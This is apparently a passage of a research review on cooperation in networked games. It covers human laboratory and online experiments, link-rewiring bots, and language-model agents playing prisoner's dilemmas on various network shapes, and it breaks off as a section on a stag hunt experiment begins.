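In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too low for the number of neighbours. They placed people on rings and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. Players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs after every round.

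In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high in the groups with fixed positions and declined in the shuffled ones. The difference in the second half of the game was narrowly significant (P = 0.039).

The second experiment used 1,163 online players in 48 sessions, each with about 24 people and 15 rounds. It covered all nine combinations of b/c and k, with shuffled controls for the three where b/c > k. In those three, cooperation on the fixed ring stopped falling by the second half. It kept declining in the other six, and combinations where b/c equaled k did no better than those where it was lower. Cooperation also declined in the shuffled controls, so high benefits alone did not sustain it.

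Cooperators also formed clusters when b/c > k, but not when b/c was lower. Inside those clusters, they received enough help that defectors no longer earned significantly more. In games with b/c > k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent in the other games. With that much random switching, the theoretical b/c threshold for two neighbours is 3.35, which the ratios of 4 and 6 both exceed.

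These switching rates allow another explanation of Traulsen and colleagues' result. They argued that frequent switching undermined the clusters, but Rand and colleagues suggest that the students switched often because they correctly judged that cooperating would not benefit them in that game. Both explanations could be correct, since people have less reason to stay in a cluster that keeps losing members.

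### Why the results differ

For games that don't reduce to a benefit and a cost, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with an equivalent ratio, (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). If R = 7, T = 10, P = 0 and S = 0, the ratio is 17/3, or 5.67. The table compares each experiment's ratio with the exact death-birth threshold for a network of the same size and degree. In small groups, this threshold is higher than k.

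| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, lattice | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Fell |
| Grujić and colleagues, lattice | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell |
| Suri and Watts, connected networks | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | 7.9 | Fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | About 3 | Stable |
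| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |

The ratio for Suri and Watts is the one Rand and colleagues calculated. The players' instructions imply 3.33, which is still far too low.

Cooperation fell on Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice even though it met the condition. Rand and colleagues point out that each of the two networks ran only once, which gives two independent observations despite the large number of students, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older players. The lattice's ratio of 5.67 may also matter, because it is just below the threshold of k + 2 = 6 that applies under the imitation rule, in which agents can also keep their own behaviour. Cooperation also failed in Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, which used b/c = 5 with four neighbours, but they had not told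 players the payoffs.

So b/c > k seems to help people cooperate, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient. It is also unclear why it helps, since the theory assumes agents that copy successful neighbours, and the earlier experiments suggest that people mostly don't. Rand and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. When b/c > k, a cooperator comes out ahead with just one cooperating neighbour. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, for example, cooperating costs 20 points and one cooperating neighbour returns 60. A person who cooperates as long as it doesn't leave them worse off would therefore keep cooperating when b/c > k and often stop otherwise.

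Ordinary reciprocity can produce the same threshold. Suppose each of a player's neighbours cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its own k neighbours that cooperated in the previous round. If the player cooperates, each neighbour's probability of cooperating in the next round rises by 1/k. Across k neighbours, the player gains one extra act of cooperation on average, which is worth b, while cooperating costs ck. The player therefore comes out ahead if b/c > k. Rand and colleagues argue that reciprocity alone can't explain their results, because people also had fixed neighbours in the games where cooperation failed. But if reciprocity has this threshold too, it should also fail in those games.

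The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists low benefit-to-cost ratios, conditional cooperation and the positions of the first cooperators among the possible reasons why experiments and theory disagree. These explanations are compatible. Moody players who start at 60 percent cooperation cooperate less over time when payoffs are modest, while a higher benefit may make them more willing to keep cooperating once they are in a cluster of cooperators. More recently, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* again found that cooperation declined on fixed networks, from an average of about 70 percent at the start to 42.8 percent by round 15.

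### How far one person's behaviour travels

Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, reported that generosity and selfishness both spread to people several steps away. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people played six rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with no two people meeting twice. For every extra unit one person contributed, each of the other three contributed 0.19 units more to their new group in the next round. People in those new groups, who had never met the first person, contributed 0.07 units more the round after. A third-step effect of 0.06 units appeared only in a version of the game where players could pay to punish one another.

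Fowler and Christakis calculated that each extra unit a person contributed in the first round led others to contribute three more units over the experiment. The three people who saw the contribution gave 1.8 of these units, and nine others two steps away gave 1.2. The total is probably too high because it includes only statistically significant effects, and effects exaggerated by chance are more likely to be significant. The regression also treats increases and decreases alike, so it cannot show whether defection spreads further than cooperation.

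Suri and Watts tested directly whether cooperation spreads to people two links away. In a third series of 20 games, they placed four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had planted neighbours and others were two links away. Those two links away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without planted cooperators. Even among direct neighbours, those with two planted cooperators contributed less than those with one, apparently because they were tempted to free ride on so much generosity.

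Distance means different things in these two studies. Suri and Watts's players kept the same neighbours for ten rounds, so influence had to pass along fixed links while everyone was also reacting to four or five other people. Fowler and Christakis's players carried their experience into a new group each time, and Suri and Watts argue that distance in such a network partly measures how long one person's behaviour persists. Fowler and Christakis's cascade result therefore applies more to agents that keep their memory when an operator moves them between teams, while Suri and Watts's result applies more to a team with a stable layout.

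Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, used simple chains of players. The experimenters controlled the first player, who contributed either 9 or 1 of 10 tokens in a game with a second player. The second player then played with a third. When the first player contributed 1 token, the second player's average contribution clearly fell, from 4.48 tokens to 2.81. When the first player contributed 9, the average rose only from 4.28 to 4.70, which was not significant. Neither behavior had a significant effect on the third player.

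That last result doesn't rule out a weak cascade. Overall, the second player contributed about 0.24 tokens more for each extra token from the first. If influence multiplied along the chain, the 8-token gap between generous and selfish first players would shrink to about 0.5 tokens by the third player (8 × 0.24 × 0.24). The observed gap was 0.29 tokens, with a standard error of about 0.75 because each condition had only 31 third players, so the experiment could not distinguish a small effect from none. The two studies' per-unit estimates at the second step are also close, at 0.04 for Liu and colleagues and 0.07 for Fowler and Christakis. Both imply that most of one person's influence is gone after two steps.

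In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) measured only spread between direct neighbours, so they provide no evidence on whether behaviour spreads further. They studied online groups of about 20 people, including some on fixed random networks with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2. On the fixed networks, both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours, but defection seems to have spread more strongly. They estimated that a defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about twice as high when all neighbours cooperated as when all defected. A cooperator's estimated odds of switching to defection were about ten times as high when all neighbours defected as when all cooperated.

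Jordan and colleagues report that defection spread in three earlier experiments on fixed networks, but cooperation did not. Players in those experiments could see their neighbours' payoffs, whereas players in Jordan and colleagues' data could not. Seeing that defectors earned more may have discouraged people from switching to cooperation. If agents respond the same way, a visible leaderboard could make defection more contagious even if no agent deliberately copies the top scorer.

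Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, applied a network analysis to experiments with different punishment rules. Cooperation spread from person to person under every rule, but it lasted longer and spread further when punishing cost the punisher little and the target a lot.

There is less evidence on how far a defector's influence spreads than on how far a cooperator's does. Suri and Watts planted defectors only in the series where nearly everyone had a planted neighbour, so they could not measure how far the defectors' influence spread. Liu and colleagues started chains with a selfish player, but each chain had only two real people.

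### Short games between strangers

These games lasted from two to about 60 rounds, and the longest took roughly an hour and a half. But the theory describes where a population ends up after behaviours have had time to take over or die out. In the 2012 experiment, cooperation was still slowly falling late in the game, so its final level may not have been stable.

The stakes in these experiments were mostly small. Rand and colleagues' online players earned an average of 93 cents on top of a fixed $3. Suri and Watts saw little change in behavior when they halved what they paid per point from one cent to half a cent, but this doesn't show how people would behave if defecting could earn them a month's wages.

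In most of these games, players made one choice that applied to all their neighbours, so they could not single out a defector. They also could not talk, build a reputation or leave. Experiments in which people can change their links often give different results.

Defecting also broke no rule. Grujić and colleagues labelled cooperation blue and defection yellow, explained what each would pay, and showed every choice to the player's neighbours after the round, so nobody could hide a defection. People who cheat on shared work often can hide it, and they may hesitate to break a rule when they would not hesitate to pick a colour. None of these experiments tested whether seeing a colleague cheat removes that hesitation.

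## Experiments with people who can change their links

People who can change their links can leave a defector and keep helping everyone else, which players on fixed networks cannot do. In simulations by Santos and colleagues, cooperators won if links changed fast enough. Results from experiments with people are mostly similar, although they depend on who controls the links and what players know about one another.

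### When a lost link outweighs the gain

Suppose a cooperating player gives up c = 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour receives b = 100. A player with four cooperating neighbours earns 200 points by cooperating and 400 by defecting, so defecting once gains 200. A link between two cooperators is worth 50 points a round to each of them, so the defector ends up worse off if one neighbour leaves for more than four rounds, or if two leave for more than two rounds. In general, if L of a player's k neighbours leave for M rounds, defecting once loses points overall when LM(b − c) > kc.

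*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) used these payoffs. The design details here come from Jordan and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data. Groups averaged 20 people, who started with about four neighbours each. After every round, the software picked pairs of players at random and showed one member of each pair what the other had just done. That player could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none. The software picked 10 percent of pairs in one condition and 30 percent in another. There were also two control conditions, one in which links stayed fixed and one in which they changed at random every round.

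Cooperation declined in both controls and in the 10 percent condition, but stayed at about 60 percent in the 30 percent condition. A rough calculation shows why the rate of link changes mattered. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so four more rounds remained on average. A link to a cooperator was therefore worth about 200 points, as much as a player gained by defecting once against four neighbours. After each round, an average of 0.95 of the 19 other players could reconsider their link with a given player in the 10 percent condition, and 2.85 could in the 30 percent condition. So even if everyone shunned defectors, a defection risked links worth at most 190 points on average in the 10 percent condition, compared with 570 in the 30 percent condition.

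Partner choice changed how defectors behaved but did not make cooperators less susceptible to defecting neighbours. Jordan and colleagues' estimates for the 30 percent condition imply that a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about 13 times as high when all its neighbours defected as when all cooperated, compared with about 10 times on the fixed networks. In the early rounds, when new links formed often, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract partners. In terms of the disease models, changeable links seem to have raised the recovery rate without lowering the transmission rate.

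### Letting players pick their partners

Players in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) decided which links to change. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds online, starting with five neighbours each. Anyone could cut a link, but a new link needed both players' consent. Everyone could see every player's last five choices. Two linked cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. A defector earned 7 from a cooperator, who lost 1.

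The number of link changes allowed ranged from one per player in the whole game to five per player after every round, with fixed networks as the control. When players could make changes every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 percent for most of the game, but it declined on the fixed networks. Even one change every third round, or three in the whole game, raised cooperation significantly. More frequent changes raised it further, but by progressively smaller amounts.

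Players knew which round was the last, and cooperation collapsed shortly before it. A defector has little to lose from being dropped when the game is almost over, so many players had probably been cooperating to keep their partners. However, *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) points out that earlier results could also arise because people who already care about others attract and keep cooperative partners. Which explanation is right matters for AI agents, because an agent that loses nothing it values when partners leave has no strategic reason to cooperate.

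The players seldom punished defectors by cutting links. Only 10 percent of link changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40 percent of the links that defectors proposed. The payoffs explain much of this, because adding a cooperator gained a player 4 points a round, while dropping a defector saved only 1. When players could make three or five changes per round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4. Players could then cut a link without giving up a chance to add one, yet cooperators still responded to defectors by defecting.

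Wang and colleagues then raised a cooperator's loss to a defector from 1 point to 5, and made two linked defectors lose 1 point each. Cuts rose to 22 percent of link changes. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation exceeded 90 percent in nine of the 12 rounds. These networks were even denser early on. In theory, a fixed network that dense does not support cooperation, so players' freedom to cut links presumably sustained it. One weakness is that only 108 people played the study's 94 games, some of them many times.

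Moving does not seem to adequately replace choosing links. In the grid experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, the ability to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. A player who moves away from a defector may also leave cooperators behind, and the defector can move too.

### Too little and too much change

Wang and colleagues found no rate of change that was too high to sustain cooperation, but Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) found one in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*. They tested nine rates, from 0 to 100 percent of pairs per round, on 1,529 people in 90 groups. The payoffs and the random selection of pairs were the same as in Rand and colleagues' experiment. Cooperation started at about 65 percent in every condition, held up best at a rate of 70 percent, and declined at rates of 0, 30 and 100 percent.

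When links changed slowly, players wanted as many partners as possible and accepted defectors. When links changed very fast, defectors reconnected to cooperators as quickly as cooperators could drop them. The cooperators then retaliated by defecting, the only way left to them.

Part of the problem was that players could create links without the other player's consent. Suppose cooperators always cut links to defectors and defectors always create links to cooperators. Since each side decides half the time, about half of all cooperator–defector pairs end up linked at any rate above zero. If a fifth of these pairs are linked at first, the share reaches one half after a single round at a rate of 100 percent, but only about a third after five rounds at 10 percent. If links needed mutual consent, cooperators could refuse them, and faster change would only exclude defectors sooner. This probably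 explains why high rates did no harm in Wang and colleagues' games.

A few links to defectors can cause a lasting drop in cooperation. Shirado and colleagues estimated that cooperators became more likely than not to defect when fewer than 41.7 percent of their neighbours had cooperated, while defectors became more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86.0 percent had.

It is less clear why, at a link-updating rate of 30 percent, cooperation held in Rand and colleagues' experiment but declined in this one. Rand and colleagues' games had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average, while these lasted 15. The earlier games may have ended too soon to show the decline.

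### Knowing who defected

Players can avoid defectors only if they can recognise them. Gallo and Yan (2015) tested separately whether it helps to know other players' past choices and whether it helps to see the network. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* describes the experiment, in which 364 people repeatedly formed links and then played a public goods game. In the basic version, players knew only their neighbours' past choices. The other versions showed them everyone's past choices, the whole network, or both.

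As summarised in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), cooperation stayed at about 50 to 60 percent when players knew everyone's past choices and at about 30 percent when they knew only their neighbours'. Seeing the network did not raise cooperation. But when players could see both the network and everyone's past choices, cooperators formed their own community and left out people with a record of defecting, PsyPost reports. According to the Keynes Fund, members of the cooperative community earned more from one another than members of the other community did. So seeing the network mainly affected who benefited from cooperation.

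A short record of past choices may be enough to sustain cooperation. Antonioni and colleagues report that in an experiment by Cuesta and colleagues, cooperation fell from 50 to 20 percent when players saw no past choices, but stayed between 50 and 60 percent when they saw the last three or the last five. In *Know Thy Neighbor*, charging for this kind of information lowered cooperation, which reached 80 to 90 percent when players could see a potential partner's last choice for free, but ended between 40 and 60 percent when they had to pay. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* adds that reputation might not be necessary, perhaps because players can still leave a partner who has just cheated them.

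### Software that rearranges people's links

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested whether simple programs (bots) could improve cooperation by offering people changes to their links. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. In every round, about 5 percent of pairs could change their link. Each person also had one bot as a neighbour, and in some conditions the bot offered that person an extra link change, which they could refuse. The table shows average cooperation in eight groups per condition.

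| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random link changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cuts of links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that offered no link changes and only cooperated or copied their neighbour's last move did little to stop the decline in cooperation. Offering players new links to cooperators did not help either, because defectors could accept the offers and the cooperators could not refuse them. A cooperator with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, pays 20 cents a round and receives 20 cents. Gaining another defecting neighbour costs that player 5 cents more a round, and losing one saves 5 cents.

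The bots that suggested cutting links separated people from defectors, but the separation was mostly temporary. The number of links fell at first, but by the last round it had returned to the level seen in groups without bots. The average group went from about six defectors to about three, so some defectors must have changed their behaviour. The bots were just as effective when people knew which neighbours were bots and which changes the bots had suggested.

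In a second experiment, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It dropped its own defecting neighbours and linked to cooperators. It then offered each cooperating neighbour a chance to cut a link to a defector or, if that neighbour had no defecting partners, to form a link with another cooperator. Eventually, more than half of its interventions were offers of new links, a method that had failed when used alone. Once people had left the defectors, new links no longer exposed them to exploitation.

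McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained software in simulation to learn its own policy for recommending which links to make or break, then tested it on people. Groups using the policy ended at 77.7 percent cooperation, while cooperation declined as usual in groups on fixed networks. The policy encouraged defectors to cooperate by moving them into small neighbourhoods made up mostly of cooperators, rather than isolating them.

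The bots that linked defectors to cooperators may have failed because they only added links. McKee and colleagues' policy also linked defectors to cooperators, but it kept the defectors' neighbourhoods small. Shirado and Christakis estimated that people are more likely to cooperate when they have fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperate, and the learned policy created both conditions for defectors. The cooperators placed beside a defector pay to help that player until the player starts cooperating.

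Other learned planners work with simulated players and do not change their links. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), the planner can influence conditional cooperators only through its own contributions. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to allocate resources across a network, then distils what it learned into explicit rules based on an agent's number of neighbours and the state of the resource. People can inspect these rules more easily than a neural network.

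### Exclusion, false reputations and new identities

Exclusion leads some defectors to cooperate. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reports that selfish players in Rand and colleagues' experiment often became isolated, and that players who had refused to cooperate were twice as eager to do so after being excluded. But Shirado and colleagues found that losing links did not seem to affect some persistent defectors. Excluded players may also end up mostly among other defectors, with far fewer than the 86 percent of cooperating neighbours at which a defector would probably switch to cooperating.

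Players can also exclude the wrong people. If they see only a player's last choice, they can't tell someone who defected in retaliation from someone who always defects. They could also exclude people for reasons unrelated to defection. In a University of Cambridge release (2015), Gallo gave the example of people separating by accent, which would be much harder to justify.

Defectors can avoid exclusion by faking their reputations. Antonioni and colleagues had students play in groups of 20, with links they could cut or propose. Players saw only how many times each neighbour or potential partner had cooperated in the last five rounds. In one version, players could secretly raise their displayed score for one round, at 4 points per step. Raising a score from 1 to 3 cost 8 points, and a defector earned 10 points a round from each cooperating neighbour, so the false score was profitable if it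 kept even one such neighbour.

About 40 percent of players regularly bought higher scores. They cooperated less than the others, displayed scores of around 3 and earned more, even after paying for the deception. Overall cooperation hardly changed, so an observer tracking only cooperation would have missed the exploitation. But inequality rose, with the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) increasing from 0.271 to 0.370. A higher price may discourage such fraud, since very few players bought scores in a trial session where each step cost 9 points.

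A defector who can return under a new name does not need to buy a better score. Players in Wang and colleagues' experiment and in Shirado and Christakis's kept the same ID throughout, so neither experiment tested this. With Wang and colleagues' original payoffs, a steady cooperator earns 4 points per round from each cooperating partner. A defector who changes names and exploits a new partner every round earns 7. If newcomers had to wait one round before anyone would link to them, the defector would earn 7 points every two rounds and the cooperator 8. AI agents may be able to change names very easily, for example by opening new accounts, so a group that relies on partner choice would need a waiting period or some other barrier to entry, which would also apply to honest newcomers.

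## Experiments with language-model agents playing games on networks

Language models have played many of the same games as people, sometimes on the same networks. The interaction graph's layout usually changed their cooperation rates by about ten percentage points or less, while the choice of model and prompt wording often changed them by much more. Restricting which agents could hear each other had larger effects than the layout did, but mostly when the prompt described the restriction to the agents.

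### Language models on the students' networks

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used language-model agents in place of the 1,229 students who had played on a lattice and on a network with hubs. The agents had the same payoffs (7, 10 and 0) and saw their neighbours' last choices and payoffs per link. The prompts called the two choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma and rely on what they had learned about it in training.

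Nine open-weight models played on the lattice, and their cooperation levels differed widely. Qwen3-32B cooperated most. Llama 4 came closest to the students, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it to compare networks.

| Average cooperation | Students, fixed | Students, shuffled | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Network with hubs | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

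When neighbours stayed fixed, hubs made little difference to Llama 4's cooperation, as with the students. Keeping the same neighbours raised its cooperation by about five points on the lattice and lowered it by about five on the network with hubs, whereas network reciprocity should have raised it on both. These differences may also be due to chance, since the curves for each network come from a single run. Because Llama 4 was chosen for its resemblance to the students on the lattice, that resemblance is weak evidence about language models in general.

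Llama 4 also reached these averages using different decision rules from the students. On the fixed lattice, its chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from theirs by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, it responded to its neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to the students.

Two populations with different rules can have the same average cooperation rate. If agents cooperate with probability p after cooperating and q after defecting, the rate settles at q/(1 − p + q), which is 30 percent both for p = 0.65 and q = 0.15 and for p = q = 0.3. But a defector keeps defecting for 6.7 rounds on average in the first population and only 3.3 in the second. The average cooperation rate therefore doesn't determine how long a defection lasts, which affects how far it can spread.

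The agents on the lattice also cooperated at similar rates. Their individual rates had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 17.0 among the students. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 6.4 if every agent had cooperated at random with the same 29.1 percent probability for about 50 rounds. On the fixed network with hubs, the standard deviation rose to 14.8, though the average cooperation rate hardly changed. Presumably an agent's position affected how it behaved. The network may therefore have had more influence on which agents cooperated than on how many did.

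### A direct test of b/c > k

Only one study appears to have tested the rule b/c > k directly with language models. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used groups of 25 agents for the same nine combinations of b/c and k, and groups of eight for the longer game, in which each agent had two neighbours and b/c was 6. They ran each condition five times.

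GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in all nine combinations. GPT-4 came closer to the rule. It cooperated a lot when it had few neighbours and b/c exceeded k, and much less as the number of neighbours rose. (The paper is inconsistent about the cases where b/c equals k.)

However, GPT-4 cooperated more in the longer game when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed fixed. Network reciprocity would produce more cooperation with fixed neighbours, so something else probably explains why GPT-4 partly followed the rule. It may have calculated, as people may also have done, that one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost of cooperating, whether or not that neighbour will be there next round.

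Unlike in the human experiment, defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in every comparison, including those where b/c exceeded k. Most GPT-4 agents still cooperated, even though they could see how many points each neighbour had earned. They don't seem to have copied the highest earners, although the theory behind b/c > k assumes that agents do.

GPT-4 responded to its neighbours' choices. Han and colleagues surrounded a single agent with four scripted neighbours, all of which cooperated for five rounds. When three of the four then began defecting, GPT-4's cooperation rate fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate stayed at or below about 50 percent throughout, and the model often alternated between cooperating and defecting.

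These results don't justify the "cannot" in the title. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and five runs per condition is a small sample. In the prompt printed in their 2024 preprint, Han and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory and to earn as many points as possible. The results therefore partly reflect how the models represent human behaviour. A better test for AI agents would leave out the instruction to pretend to be human, use current models and let an operator replace low scorers with copies of high scorers.

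### Regular, small-world and random networks

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) compared network shapes using 50 agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Every agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour and could treat each one differently. Its prompt included its own Myers-Briggs personality type (one of 16), the type of the neighbour it was playing, the history between the two, and the share of all its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

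The table shows how often both agents on a link cooperated over 20 rounds. The runs with 50 agents differ in their random links and personality assignments. In the small-world networks, Qiu randomly rewired either 10 or 50 percent of the links.

| Run | Regular | Small-world, 10% rewired | Small-world, 50% rewired | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first run | 47.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
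| 50 agents, second run | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 54.5% |
| 50 agents, third run | 52.1% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| 100 agents | 55.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 300 agents | 55.0% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Clustering with 50 agents | 0.090 | 0.343 | 0.138 | 0.261 |

The regular network came first in all five runs, so its lead is probably not pure chance, but the lead was often small. It was never more than about five points over the lightly rewired network, while the regular network's own result varied by 17 points between runs with 50 agents.

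Qiu argues that local clusters protect cooperators and that shortcuts let exploiters reach them. The clustering figures don't fit this explanation, because the regular network had the lowest clustering of the four. A ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side would have a clustering of 0.5. The "regular" network has a clustering of 0.090, so it looks more like a random network in which every agent has exactly four neighbours. If so, the results may depend more on how evenly the links are distributed. Rewiring makes the number of neighbours less equal, a scale-free network makes it very unequal, and cooperation fell in that order in four of the five runs. This explanation fits the numbers better, but it is only a guess because Qiu did not test it separately.

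The effect nearly disappeared with other small models. Gemma's rate of mutual cooperation was 14.3 percent on the regular network and 13.2 percent on the heavily rewired one. Qwen's rates were 6.3 and 5.1 percent. Gemma's highest rate was 18.2 percent, on the scale-free network.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Groups of eight agents played 16 rounds of a game in which cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, agents could add or drop links. Most models cooperated most when the starting network was random:

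| Model (all eight agents the same) | Small-world start | Scale-free start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues suggest that random links let agents interact more broadly. But the starting networks also differed in how many links they had. In the groups that mixed all four models, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours in the small-world network, 3.5 in the scale-free one and 2.5 in the random one. With eight agents, each can have at most seven neighbours, so the small-world network was almost complete. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of randomness from the effect of having fewer neighbours.

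The budget rule makes this worse. Each agent started with $1 and had to defect if it could not afford to cooperate. If nobody cooperated in return, an agent with six neighbours, which paid 30 cents each time it cooperated, could do so only three times, compared with ten times for an agent with two neighbours. Some of the defection in the dense network may therefore have come from agents that had run out of money.

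The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qiu held the number of links roughly constant and probably compared networks where links were spread evenly among agents with networks where they were spread unevenly. Fardnia and colleagues probably compared dense networks with sparse ones. Neither study provides good evidence that a lattice is better or worse for language-model agents than a random network.

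### Personalities, prompts and hubs

Changes to the prompt in these studies affected cooperation more than most changes in topology did. When Qiu's agents played in pairs, "Thinking" types cooperated 21.7 percent of the time and "Feeling" types 76.4 percent. Fardnia and colleagues found 65 percent cooperation with neutral instructions and 93 percent when the prompt asked agents to maximise society's wealth. Even asking them to maximise their own wealth raised cooperation, to 89 percent. Perhaps stating any goal led the models to reason about the long-run gains from cooperating.

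Qiu also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Without the line that reported how many neighbours had cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45 to 25 percent. Removing the history with the particular neighbour changed almost nothing. The agents could punish one defector while cooperating with everyone else, but they seem to have rarely done so. They responded mostly to how many of their neighbours had cooperated. A larger model might use the history better.

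The personalities of the hubs affected cooperation much more than the overall shape of the network did. In a scale-free network of 50 agents, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents the same personality and left the others random. Cooperation was 28.0 percent when these hubs were "ENTJ" types, whose prompt described a goal-oriented leader that dislikes weakness, and 67.5 percent when they were "ESFJ" types, described as valuing harmony and sensitive to others' needs. It was 43.8 percent when all agents had random personalities. The direction was the same in two further runs and in networks of 100 and 300 agents, although the gap shrank to 23 percentage points in the largest.

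Some of this effect requires no spread. In a scale-free network of this kind, the best-connected tenth of agents, the hubs, have about a third of all link ends, so roughly half of the links involve a hub. Changing the hubs' personality directly changes behaviour on all of those links. Neighbours could also see the hub's personality type and may have reacted to the label. Testing whether cooperation spread beyond the hubs would require looking only at links between non-hub agents.

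Agents in Santos and Pacheco's simulations could copy a successful hub. Qiu's agents could react to a hub, but they kept their assigned personalities for the whole game. The finding still gives designers a reason to pay the most attention to the instructions of agents that handle a large share of the interactions, if there are only a few of them.

### What happens when agents copy high scorers

None of the experiments described so far included the payoff-based copying that the theory assumes. De Curtò and de Zarzà added it with a formula outside the language model in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*. Each of their 40 agents had a probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. After every round, the formula adjusted this probability based on what higher-earning neighbours did, the payoffs from the agent's own past choices, and advice from a language model.

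Cooperation peaked at 80 percent with the full formula and at 55 percent when the language model alone decided. After 30 rounds, de Curtò and de Zarzà forced 15 percent of the agents to defect. Groups using the formula recovered within eight rounds, while cooperation barely rose or fell in groups relying on the language model alone. Groups using the formula stopped recovering somewhere between 15 and 30 percent forced defectors, and repeated shocks did more damage than a single large one.

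Network reciprocity is unlikely to explain the higher cooperation, because the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was far below the average number of neighbours (k). The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to a b/c of 7/3, or about 2.3, while agents in the small-world network had six neighbours on average. Other parts of the formula, such as learning from one's own rewards, may explain most of the increase. Language-model advice also helped, with cooperation about ten points higher than with the best replacement that used only a neural network.

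Small-world networks had the most cooperation and the least inequality in de Curtò and de Zarzà's study. Scale-free and random networks ranked next for cooperation, in an order that depended on the measure. Qiu's results only partly agree with this ranking. The lightly rewired small-world network had more cooperation than the scale-free one in all five 20-round runs with Llama, but not in a 100-round run or with Gemma or Qwen. Because de Curtò and de Zarzà imposed the copying rule themselves, their results apply to a system whose operator adjusts agents by score, and are not evidence that language models copy successful neighbours when left alone.

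### Telling agents who can hear whom

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) changed the message graph but kept the interaction graph complete. Four agents, each running on a different model (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek), played a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. An agent that hunted hare always earned 3, and an agent that hunted stag while another hunted hare earned nothing. Before choosing, each agent sent a nonbinding one-word message.

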